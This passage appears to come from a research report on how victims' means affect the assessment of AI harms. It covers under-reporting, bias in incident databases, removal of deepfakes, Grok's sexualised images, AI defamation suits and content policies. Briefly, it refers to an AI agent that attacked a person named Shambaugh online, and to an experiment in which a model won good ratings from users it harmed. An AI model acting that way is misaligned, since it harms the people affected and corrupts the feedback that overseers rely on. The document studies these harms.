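|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $25,000 | 38.3 | 39% | 56% |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 22.4 | 54% | 43% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 23.5 | 41% | 44% |
| $100,000–$199,999 | 17.7 | 50% | 51% |
| $200,000 or more | 22.1 | 35% | 49% |

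The poorest households suffered the most violence, but in 2024 they also had the highest reporting rate. Their rate rose by 17 percentage points in one year, though some of that rise may be noise because the 2024 figures come from about half the usual sample. Still, the survey gives little support for assuming that poor victims are always the least likely to report a harm. Legal status and age seem to be better predictors of whether victims report, at least for crimes that people take to the police.

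Victims have many reasons for not reporting. Tapp and Coen mention fear of reprisal, not wanting to get the offender into trouble, a belief that the police could not or would not help, and a feeling that the matter was private or trivial. Victims may also fear the authorities. In a 2012 survey cited by Gonçalves and colleagues, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about their own or other people's immigration status. Among unauthorised immigrants the figure was 70%.

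Why victims stay silent affects how an assessor should correct the records. If they are afraid, the unreported incidents may be at least as bad as the reported ones. If they thought the matter was trivial, counting each unreported incident as equal to a reported one overstates the harm. In the group that reports 5%, if the 950 unreported incidents were on average half as bad as the 50 reported ones, the total harm would equal that of 525 reported incidents, not 1,000.

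### What reaches the AI incident databases

AI incident databases depend mostly on the press, so a victim's story usually has to interest a journalist before it can count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises that AI caused it.
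3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The effects of the filters multiply. If a case has an 80% chance of passing each one, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. At 50% each, its chance is 1.6%. A moderate disadvantage at every filter therefore makes a case about 17 times less likely to appear.

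Mengesha and colleagues think a database is most likely to include a sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal, well-resourced victim who speaks English. Shambaugh fits this description well. He recognised the author as an AI agent, wrote about it the same day, and had readers who could pass the story on. The bookkeeper might fail at the second filter by assuming a person wrote the article. Mengesha and colleagues' example of a harm that would probably go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim has the resources to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

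The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit cases. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them (84%) from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across by chance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the articles are almost all in English and that press coverage may favor some harmed groups over others. It also warns against using the number of articles about an incident to measure public interest. One prolific contributor stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

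Other databases have similar gaps. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in the AIAAIC database were in the United States, compared with 6.5% in the UK and 5.9% in China. Differences in AI use may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a platform, rather than from a child.

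Gradual harms are also likely to go unrecorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, which makes it hard to include harms that accumulate. Months of low-level harassment might never produce an event that a newspaper would cover, although Ofcom's interviews suggest that repeated exposure can do the most severe harm.

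These biases probably change over time, which makes trends in the counts less reliable. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and the loss of coverage is probably the larger effect. A single disclosure can also greatly change a count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 concerned individual people, so nearly all of the increase must have come from entries that covered many cases at once. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

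### The case for multiplying

Economists have a standard argument for correcting penalties when many harms go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily make injurers pay more than the harm they caused only if the injurers had a significant chance of escaping liability. If *H* is the harm and *q* is the chance that the injurer has to pay for it, damages should be

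*D* = *H* / *q*

The injurer's expected cost is then *q* × *D* = *H*, the full harm.

Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes invents accusations that cost their targets $10,000 each, and the company could prevent each one by spending $2,000. If one target in twenty makes a successful claim, the company expects to pay only $500 per accusation, so letting them happen is cheaper. Multiplying damages by twenty, to $200,000, raises the expected payment to $10,000 and makes prevention cheaper. The company still wouldn't spend $12,000 to prevent a $10,000 harm, nor should it if the aim is to minimize total costs.

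The argument holds even without sympathy for the poor, because someone who counts every dollar of loss equally, setting *w* to 1 for everybody, should still want the company to face the full cost of what it does. The correction depends on the reporting rate, not the victim's income. If rich victims of investment fraud are too embarrassed to complain, their losses warrant a multiplier for the same reason as those of undocumented workers who fear deportation.

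A single multiplier for everyone would not be enough. Suppose that every report leads to a successful claim in the two groups that report 40% and 5% of their 1,000 incidents. Together they report 22.5% of incidents, so a court that used the average would multiply damages by about 4.4. For a $10,000 harm, an injurer would expect to pay about $17,800 if the victim came from the first group and about $2,200 if she came from the second. He would have too much reason to protect the first group and still too little to protect the second.

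For harm assessments, the argument supports correcting the number of incidents, not the severity of each one. If the bookkeeper complains about a false article and nineteen people like her stay silent, their silence doesn't make her loss any larger. A moderator deciding whom to help first should therefore score only her own loss, but a developer deciding how much to test for false accusations should treat her complaint as a sign of about twenty cases. Raising the severity score of each case as well would be double counting.

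Larger damages could also change the reporting rate used to calculate them. If a successful claim pays $200,000, more victims will find a lawyer willing to take their case. If one in five victims then succeeds, the company's expected cost rises to $40,000 for a $10,000 harm. Courts would have to lower the multiplier as claims became more common. A multiplier also does nothing when nobody can identify the injurer, as nearly happened with the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

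### How far to trust a correction

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) cites research that found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. If victims reported large and small losses equally often, a 4.8% reporting rate would put the actual total at about $50 billion. But the FTC says that the scale of under-reporting is poorly understood, especially for large losses, and its own estimates range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions.

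Estimates for the whole population depend as heavily on the assumed reporting rate. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) adjusted losses reported to the FBI for under-reporting and estimated the true cost at no less than $119 billion a year. Consumers reported about $12.8 billion in fraud losses to the FTC's database for 2024, roughly a ninth as much.

Using the raw reports assumes that victims report everything. The FTC's lowest estimate for older adults is more than four times the reported amount. Assessors can use a range and check whether their decision changes within it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The FTC's range spans a factor of eight, which is wide but informative.

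Prominent people complicate the correction because they may attract more attackers. In Sparks's terms, fame can increase a target's attractiveness while reducing the attacker's impunity. A deepfake of a celebrity, for example, will find an audience more easily than one of a bookkeeper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that records show 40 deepfakes for every 1,000 well-known people and 10 for every 1,000 private individuals. If well-known people report 40% of cases, their true figure is 100 per 1,000. The true figure for private individuals is 200 if they report 5% of cases, but only 50 if they report 20%. The two groups are at equal risk if private individuals report 10%. An assessor can therefore tell which group is at greater risk by knowing only whether private individuals' reporting rate is above or below 10%.

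Multiplying the number of complaints doesn't help where nobody complains, because the result is still zero. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the gameable users gave the model good ratings for harming them, so scaling up their feedback would have made the problem worse. Someone has to look for victims like these. Williams and colleagues suggest carefully inspecting suspicious conversations from the model's training. For harms to people who never use the model, developers and regulators could ask a random sample of the public what has happened to them, as the crime survey does.

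## What happens when victims seek removal, redress or a reply

Victims who do complain still need an effective way to get a remedy. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between halting a harm, correcting it and compensating for it. A platform can halt a harm by removing a sexual deepfake, a published reply can correct a false accusation, and a court can order compensation. Hopkins and colleagues argue that power affects which of these remedies victims get, but they reason from stylised markets and do not measure outcomes.

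Most victims get poor results whether they seek removal, redress or a reply. That makes the harms worse, but it isn't a reason to score a poor victim's harm above a rich victim's. In the earlier formula for the loss that remains after a remedy, *L* × (1 − *r* × *c* × *u*), *u* is the chance that a particular victim can use a claim successfully. If *u* is close to zero for everybody, rich and poor victims are left with about the same share of their losses. Adjusting scores for victims' resources therefore requires evidence that *u* differs between rich and poor victims.

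### Reports to platforms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested X's reporting system by posting 50 AI-generated nude images of people who do not exist, then reporting each one while posing as the person shown. They reported half of the images through X's own form for non-consensual nudity and the other half as copyright claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices.

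X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images in the other group within three weeks and took no action against the five accounts that had posted those. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if X made only ten decisions, one for each account, the probability of getting this split by chance would be 1 in 252.

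Many victims cannot use copyright claims to get photos removed. The copyright in a photo belongs to whoever took it, so a woman whose former partner took the picture has no claim. Anyone who does file a claim has to give their full name and address, which someone hiding from a stalker may not want to do. Li and colleagues note that many victims cannot afford services that file claims for them.

The audit compared routes using fictional women who did not differ in money, followers or legal help, so the results don't show whether X would have treated a better-connected victim differently. One real case suggests that it might. In January 2024, a sexual deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X in about 17 hours before the platform suspended the account that had posted it. X then temporarily blocked searches for her name. But her fame also attracted that audience,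 and X may have reacted more to the press coverage of it than to anything Swift could do.

Copyright claims work less well outside large platforms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied more than 54,000 DMCA reports about intimate images. For images with no commercial purpose, more than half of the reported addresses disappeared from Google Search within 48 hours, but the websites hosting them removed only about 4% in that time. The median address stayed online for more than 45 days. Most of the heavily reported sites were small, so a contact at a major platform would have done little to help a victim get images removed from them.

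### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, signed in the United States in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

According to the National Law Review, a removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person shown did not consent, and contact details. Victims no longer need to pay for a lawyer or happen to own the copyright, so a rule like this should narrow the gap between victims with and without means.

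The FTC (2026) began enforcing the rule on the day it took effect. It had already written to 15 companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, and it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the agency also warned a dozen sites that use AI to undress people in photos. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. But the Act does not let a victim, rich or poor, sue a platform that ignores her, so under it she can only complain to the FTC and wait for the agency to act.

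Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act too. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, also describes the first seizures of web domains in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

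It is harder to tell whether platforms remove images on time. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, which some victims would not have. Indicator did not submit any reports, so it did not test whether the forms work. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to publish how many requests they receive and what share they comply with. Without such figures, an assessor has no good basis for rating sexual deepfakes as less severe on the ground that victims can now get them removed.

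The 48-hour deadline is also long compared with how quickly posts spread. Li and colleagues chose the length of their audit knowing that online content peaks within 30 hours. Suppose a post gets half of its views on the first day, and each later day brings half as many as the day before. If the victim reports it immediately and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the post will have had 75% of its views before it is removed. If she needs a day to find out about the post, the figure is 87.5%, and if she needs five days, it is over 99%. Friends and followers can therefore help a victim by telling her sooner. This model fits a post in a feed, but an image that appears whenever someone searches for her name can gain viewers for years, so even a late removal would prevent much of the harm.

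Finding the images is often the most laborious part of getting them removed. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li points out that survivors still have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it, and start again when it reappears on another site. If a victim finds an image on 60 pages and each report takes 20 minutes, reporting them all takes 20 hours. Some victims can pay for help or share the work with close friends. Victims with more means plausibly get more images removed, but neither the audit nor Indicator's check tested this.

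Victims can also pay for help that doesn't work. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold "sextortion relief" to people whom criminals were blackmailing with sexual images. The agency alleged that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted the company's activities. An assessor who counted every paid service as capacity to respond would have rated those customers as better protected than people who could not afford the fee.

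The rule may also harm other people. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that it creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Platforms have legal immunity if they wrongly remove a lawful image in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they wrongly keep an unlawful one. If a moderator sees a 1% chance that a request is valid and that ignoring it would bring the maximum penalty, keeping the image has an expected cost of about $531, while removing it costs the platform almost nothing. Pfefferkorn worries that people will misuse the process against trans people and against sex workers who post consensual images of themselves. Those targeted would then need the means to get their posts restored.

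Removing images also does not stop people from making new ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three forums where people made sexual deepfakes and found that new US regulation had not suppressed their activity. That result came before the 48-hour duty took effect, so it shows how well the law deters people, not how well platforms comply. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that the Act's requirements are ambiguous enough that a company could do the bare minimum.

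### The Grok images

xAI has built its chatbot Grok into X, and in December 2025 it gave Grok the ability to edit images. A user could then reply to a woman's photo, ask Grok to undress her, and see the result appear publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all of this.

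Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks, some of them of minors. They then measured how often this still happened after the first wave. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and used an AI model and human annotators to examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of these (roughly 1,500), Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. The model could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or moderators had deleted some of them. Even if all of these had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%.

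About 81% of the people depicted presented as feminine. Content creators made up 25.1% of the targets, celebrities 23.9%, and private individuals 22.7%. The rest included adult performers, politicians and other public-facing people. Since there are far more private individuals than celebrities, any one celebrity was much more likely to be targeted. These categories are a poor guide to a victim's means, because a content creator may have 3,000 followers, no lawyer and an income that depends on staying on X, and a private individual may be a wealthy surgeon.

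In January and February 2026, a victim could file the same kind of nudity report that had failed all 25 times in the 2024 audit, try a copyright claim if Grok had altered a photo she took herself, or go to the police. X has since added an option to report content under the Take It Down Act. However, the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, and many of the requests Fontana and colleagues found were for something less explicit. About 60% involved making a person's appearance more revealing, 54% involved a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity (a request could count in several groups). A victim whom Grok had shown in a bikini might have no valid removal request under the Act, even if she understood the law well.

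The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. Techdirt reported in July that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, that a number of people were suing xAI, and that xAI was suing a user. That month, xAI went to court to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools. Techdirt considered the law badly drafted and probably unconstitutional. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a June investigation that found those deepfakes still available.

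The June report gives reason to doubt that fame protects people. The women in those images were well known, and some could presumably afford excellent lawyers, yet the images were still there. Better safeguards on Grok would have protected both them and the private individuals. A regulator that forces a company to add such safeguards helps even victims who would never have complained, without having to assess anyone's income.

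### Going to court

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, estimated in its 2022 *Justice Gap* report that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems of all types that substantially affected them. They sought help for only about a quarter of those problems. Among people who had not sought help with at least one problem, 46% mentioned worries about the cost.

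The 92% figure covers matters such as evictions, debts and benefits, but it doesn't show how much a lawyer would have helped. Measuring that requires comparing similar people with and without one. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a randomized trial in a Massachusetts court that offered some tenants facing eviction full representation and gave others only limited help. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the second.

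But in an earlier experiment on appeals over unemployment benefits, an offer of representation by Harvard law students had no clear effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed the decision (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012, *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance*). Most claimants won with or without the offer. A lawyer probably matters more when the procedure is complicated and the other side has a lawyer. A defamation suit against an AI company fits that description, so *u* in such cases very likely depends on the claimant's means.

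This cannot be confirmed from the best-known AI defamation suits, because every claimant had substantial means. Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist found the claim was false and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had no recoverable losses and partly because, as a public figure, he had to meet a stricter standard of fault.

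Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist with a large online following, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within four months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google over other false statements. In the same year Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because AI summaries in its search results falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

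| Suit | The claimant's means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A national radio audience and a lawyer | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A large political following and lawyers | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same, plus the earlier settlement | No judgment by the end of 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | An established business with sales records | No judgment by the end of 2025 |

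Walters had a large audience and lost, so a large audience is not enough to win. Starbuck's following may have helped him more, since he could embarrass Meta in front of it, but Meta might have settled with anyone who had an equally strong case. Wolf River's advantage is evidence. It says customers cancelled contracts because of the summaries, and cancellations leave a record. Our bookkeeper would have to prove that an employer rejected her because of a false article, and employers rarely tell applicants why they rejected them.

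The lack of a claimant like the bookkeeper is suggestive, but the economics of such a case make it less surprising. Suppose her claim is worth $10,000, she has a 75% chance of winning, and the case would take a lawyer 100 hours. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would expect to earn $2,500, or $25 an hour, and would probably turn her down. A richer claimant with the same claim could pay a lawyer $300 an hour, or $30,000 in all. Because each side in the United States usually pays its own lawyers, he would expect to lose about $22,500 by suing, though he might still do it to clear his name. Suing over a small harm is therefore a bad way for anyone to recover money, but rich people can afford to sue for other reasons.

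### What follows an AI incident

Lawsuits are only one possible response. Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC database. They sorted the responses into four groups:

- Acknowledgement, such as a public outcry or a company statement: 54% of incidents.
- Attribution, meaning an investigation or the start of legal action: 47%.
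- Remedy, meaning penalties, compensation, or the removal of content or a product: 25%.
- Reform, such as a redesigned system or a new law: 20%.

These figures overstate victims' prospects, because "acknowledgement" includes statements in which a company denied everything, and "remedy" includes fines, which usually go to the state. Victims received compensation in only 65 incidents, or about 6%, although someone began legal action in 176.

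A language model did most of the sorting. When Xiao and colleagues checked it against human coders, it was 87% accurate on actions, so small figures such as the 6% are rough. Because the database draws mainly on news stories, it may miss private settlements, but it also misses victims whom no journalist noticed, and they probably did worse than those in the news.

People who never used the system had the least influence. They started 27 of the legal actions and contributed to a few public outcries, but the analysis did not link them to any other kind of response. Shambaugh and the bookkeeper both belong to this group, and unlike customers, they cannot cancel a subscription or ask for a refund.

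Xiao and colleagues write that legal action is more accessible to people and organisations with resources. This is a reasonable reading of the cases, but they did not record what resources victims had or compare results on that basis. In one of their cases, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation, a sum that a lawyer's bill could easily exceed. In another, DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices. A class action lets thousands of people with small claims share one set of lawyers, so no victim has to afford them alone. This works when a system harms many people in the same way, so it would not have helped the target of a single fabricated article.

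### Whether a reply reaches the same readers

Shambaugh's reply seemed to persuade the people who read it. But how many people read a reply matters less than how many of them had read the accusation. Suppose 10,000 people read a false article and 20,000 read the reply, but only 1,500 read both. The reply has reached 15% of the article's readers, and another 18,500 people have learned of the accusation from the reply.

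Studies of political misinformation suggest that corrections often reach few of the people who saw the original claim. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) used Americans' web-browsing records from the 2016 election campaign and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the fake news articles they addressed. X tries to reach the same readers by attaching Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate, to the original post. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai and colleagues, 2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts, and suggests that the notes arrived too late, after the posts had spread.

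A false claim can also keep hurting a victim's reputation among readers who accept the correction. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) describes experiments in which people read a false claim about a politician and then an immediate correction. They believed the correction but still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the claim.

These studies concern public claims and show that replies generally work badly, but the researchers did not vary how well known the target was. A famous target has a better chance of reaching the original readers, because newspapers may carry the reply. The bookkeeper might do better by asking the site to correct the article, since all later readers would see the correction. She would need an editor who answers. Shambaugh found one at Ars Technica, but found nobody behind the agent who would answer him.

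### Who gets sympathy

Whether a complaint succeeds also depends on how people see the person who makes it. In *The Ideal Victim*, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie (1986) described the kind of person others most readily accept as a victim. His example was an old woman walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister. A big man hits her, takes her bag and spends the money on drink or drugs. She is weak, she was doing something respectable, nobody can blame her for being where she was, and the attacker is a bad man she did not know. Christie added that she must be strong enough to make people listen, but not strong enough to threaten important interests.

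By this account, a lack of resources can help a victim as well as hurt her. The bookkeeper would get more sympathy than a celebrity if people heard about her. Shambaugh was easily heard and was doing unpaid work for the public, but some readers thought he was overreacting. The adult performers among Grok's targets may fail Christie's test of respectability even if they are poor and have no one to help them. An assessor who raised scores for victims who seemed vulnerable might therefore favour sympathetic victims over needy ones. Assessors would be less likely to make that error if they asked whether the victim can pay a lawyer or how long she can go without income.

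Secondary victimisation is researchers' term for the harm that a bad response adds to the original offence. A police officer might blame the victim for taking a photo, or a platform might make her describe it repeatedly and then reject her report. Fontana and colleagues summarise two interview studies with survivors of image-based sexual abuse. In one, McGlynn and colleagues (2021) spoke to 75 people and found harms well beyond immediate distress, including isolation and a sense that their whole existence was under threat. In the other, by Li and colleagues (2026), survivors described platforms' reporting processes as opaque, hostile and ineffective.

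Secondary victimisation can make it sensible for a victim not to report. Suppose that removing an image would spare her 40 points of harm, but a report has a 50% chance of success and would cause her 30 points of distress. She expects to gain 20 points and lose 30, so she is better off not reporting. If a friend or lawyer handles the report and her distress falls to 10 points, reporting becomes worthwhile, even though the platform treats the report no differently.

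The interviews explain why reporting hurts, but they do not show that it hurts poor victims more, and a sample may not include poor victims at all. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), for example, studied young and educated victims, who probably find online forms easier than most people do.

### Comparing victims by their means

Much of this evidence suggests that sexual deepfakes and false accusations are harder for any victim to remedy, which would raise their base scores. Only comparisons between victims with different means can support adjusting a score for the victim's capacity to respond and recover.

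| Evidence | What it compares | Bearing on a modifier for resources |
|---|---|---|
| X audit by Li and colleagues | Two reporting routes | None directly |
| Eviction experiment | Tenants offered a lawyer or limited help | Supports one, for complicated cases |
| Unemployment experiment | Claimants with or without an offer of help | Counts against one, for simpler cases |
| AI defamation suits | Claimants who all had means | None, because poorer claimants are missing |
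| Responses studied by Xiao and colleagues | Types of response | None directly |
| Studies of corrections | Readers who did or did not see a correction | None directly |

Researchers could adapt the X audit to test whether platforms' responses depend on who reports an image. They would post similar fabricated images of fictional people and send every report through the same form, but vary the apparent sender. Some reports would come from new accounts with no followers, some from accounts with a large following, and some from a law firm acting for the person depicted. If platforms remove 60% of images for the first group and 80% for another, about 80 images in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 240 images, compared with 50 in the original audit.

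Such an audit would measure how platforms treat the reports they receive. It would miss victims who never find the image or can't bring themselves to report it. To count them, researchers would need to follow real victims from the day the image appeared, and record their savings, support and legal help before anyone knew how the case would end.

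## Public figures and private individuals in content rules

Courts and platforms rarely know how much money a victim has, but they often know whether she is famous. American defamation law has used fame as a rough guide to a victim's capacity to respond since 1974, when the Supreme Court let states make it easier for private individuals than for public figures to sue over false statements. The Court did so partly because private individuals have less chance to reply. Platforms now draw a similar line in their content rules, but in practice they and AI developers often protect famous people better than private individuals.

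### Gertz v. Robert Welch

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials could win damages for a false statement about their official conduct only if they proved "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court feared that critics would otherwise keep quiet whenever they could not prove every fact. In 1967 it extended the rule to public figures outside government, including a university football coach.

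Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for a family suing a police officer who had shot their son. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc. (1974)*, the magazine of the ultraconservative John Birch Society called him a "Communist-fronter" in 1969, and he sued. He had published several books and served in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) that he was a private individual and did not have to prove actual malice. States could let private individuals win by proving a lesser fault, such as negligence, but could not hold publishers liable without fault.

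The Court gave two reasons for treating private individuals differently:

- Access to channels of reply. A victim's first remedy is to contradict the lie. Public figures usually have "significantly greater access to the channels of effective communication", so private individuals are more vulnerable to injury.
- Voluntary exposure. People who run for office or push themselves into a public controversy accept closer scrutiny. Private individuals have not done so, and are therefore "more deserving of recovery".

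The Court considered voluntary exposure the more important reason. In the formula *p* × *L* × *w*, access to channels of reply affects *L*, because the same lie does more damage when nobody hears the answer. Voluntary exposure does not change the size of the loss. It works a little like *w*, since people who did not seek attention have a stronger claim to redress, but it depends on what people chose and not on how badly off they are, so a rich recluse would have a stronger claim than a penniless activist.

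The actual malice rule is also meant to protect useful criticism, a purpose unrelated to the victim. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the rule heavily burdens victims and that many deserving ones would lose their cases. So an assessor can't infer from public figures' weaker legal protection that lies hurt them less.

The Court acknowledged in a footnote that rebuttal seldom undoes the harm and that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie", but it still considered the chance to reply relevant. Its relevance depends on how well replies work. If a reply undoes 60% of the harm to a public figure and 10% of the harm to a private individual, the private individual is left with more than twice the loss (90% against 40%). If the figures are 10% and 2%, the private individual is left with only about 9% more (98% against 90%). The studies of corrections in the previous section suggest that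 the smaller gap may often be more realistic.

The justices considered judging each victim's situation separately, but rejected this because the results would be unpredictable and the lower courts would be too hard to supervise. They chose broad rules, knowing that the reasons for a rule would not hold in every case. They also rejected an earlier proposal to require actual malice whenever the subject was of public interest, whoever the victim was. Under that proposal, private individuals caught up in the news would have had no recourse unless they could prove actual malice, and judges would have had to decide which subjects were of public interest.

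Under *Gertz*, a victim's fame affects how much fault she has to prove, but the jury measures her loss separately, so the rule is not quite a severity modifier. A private individual who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including humiliation and mental anguish, but she can't get punitive damages. Her lack of an audience may therefore help her twice, by lowering the standard of fault and by making her actual injury larger. This isn't double counting, because the court decides fault and injury separately.

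The actual malice standard seems secure for now. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Alan Dershowitz, a former Harvard law professor who had sued CNN and lost under the standard. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* (2026), writing that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims to damages. According to Quinn, in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, no other justice has shown interest in reconsidering the standard.

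Gorsuch raised a more practical objection in an earlier dissent (2021). Courthouse News reported his argument that social media can make people "famous" overnight, and that the doctrine has left far more people without redress than anyone could have predicted. *A Response to Justice Gorsuch* (Tofel and Kutner, 2022) disputes his premises and argues that no credible evidence shows the *Sullivan* rule has degraded journalism. For a harm assessment, the state of journalism matters less than whether a newly famous person can make herself heard.

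### Meta's four tiers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta counts four groups as public figures: state and national government officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers on social media, and people who receive substantial news coverage. Meta sorts its protections into four tiers, each adding to the ones before.

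| Tier | Whom it protects | Examples of what Meta removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Calls for someone's suicide, severe sexualised commentary, derogatory sexualised drawings or digitally altered images |
| 2 | All minors, private adults, and limited-scope public figures, such as activists, journalists and people with involuntary fame | Claims about sexual activity, dehumanising comparisons, rankings by appearance |
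| 3 | Private minors, private adults who report the post themselves, and minors with involuntary fame | Targeted cursing, attacks on character or ability, expressions of contempt |
| 4 | Private minors | Accusations of crime, videos of physical bullying |

Even in Tier 1, Meta protects adult public figures from mockery of an illness or calls for their death only if someone purposefully exposes them to the attack, for instance by tagging them.

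Meta says it distinguishes public figures from private individuals because it wants to allow discussion, including criticism of people in the news or with a large audience. It does not mention public figures' ability to reply. It cites a greater effect on the victim only for minors, because bullying can have more emotional impact on them. Meta has therefore adopted the categories in *Gertz* mainly to protect speech, although private individuals still get more protection.

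A definition of "public figure" based on office or press coverage is a poor guide to who can reply. Under such a definition, a state legislator with 2,000 followers is a public figure, but a content creator with 900,000 is not unless the press covers her, even though her reply could reach far more people.

The tiers also don't follow the severity of the harm. Suppose someone posts an article on Facebook that calls our bookkeeper insecure and incompetent. Meta should remove it under Tier 3 if she reports it, because it attacks her character and ability. But Tier 3 makes an exception for criminal allegations against adults. If the article accused her of stealing from clients, which would be far worse for a bookkeeper, this policy would not protect her. The exception has a good purpose, since people need to be able to accuse someone who has attacked or robbed them, and moderators usually can't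 tell whether an accusation is true.

Meta's requirement that private adults report posts themselves creates a similar problem. Meta says this helps it understand whether the person feels bullied, which is sensible because friends often swear at each other as a joke. But the victim has to find the post before she can report it, so her strongest protections depend on her having the time and knowledge to use them.

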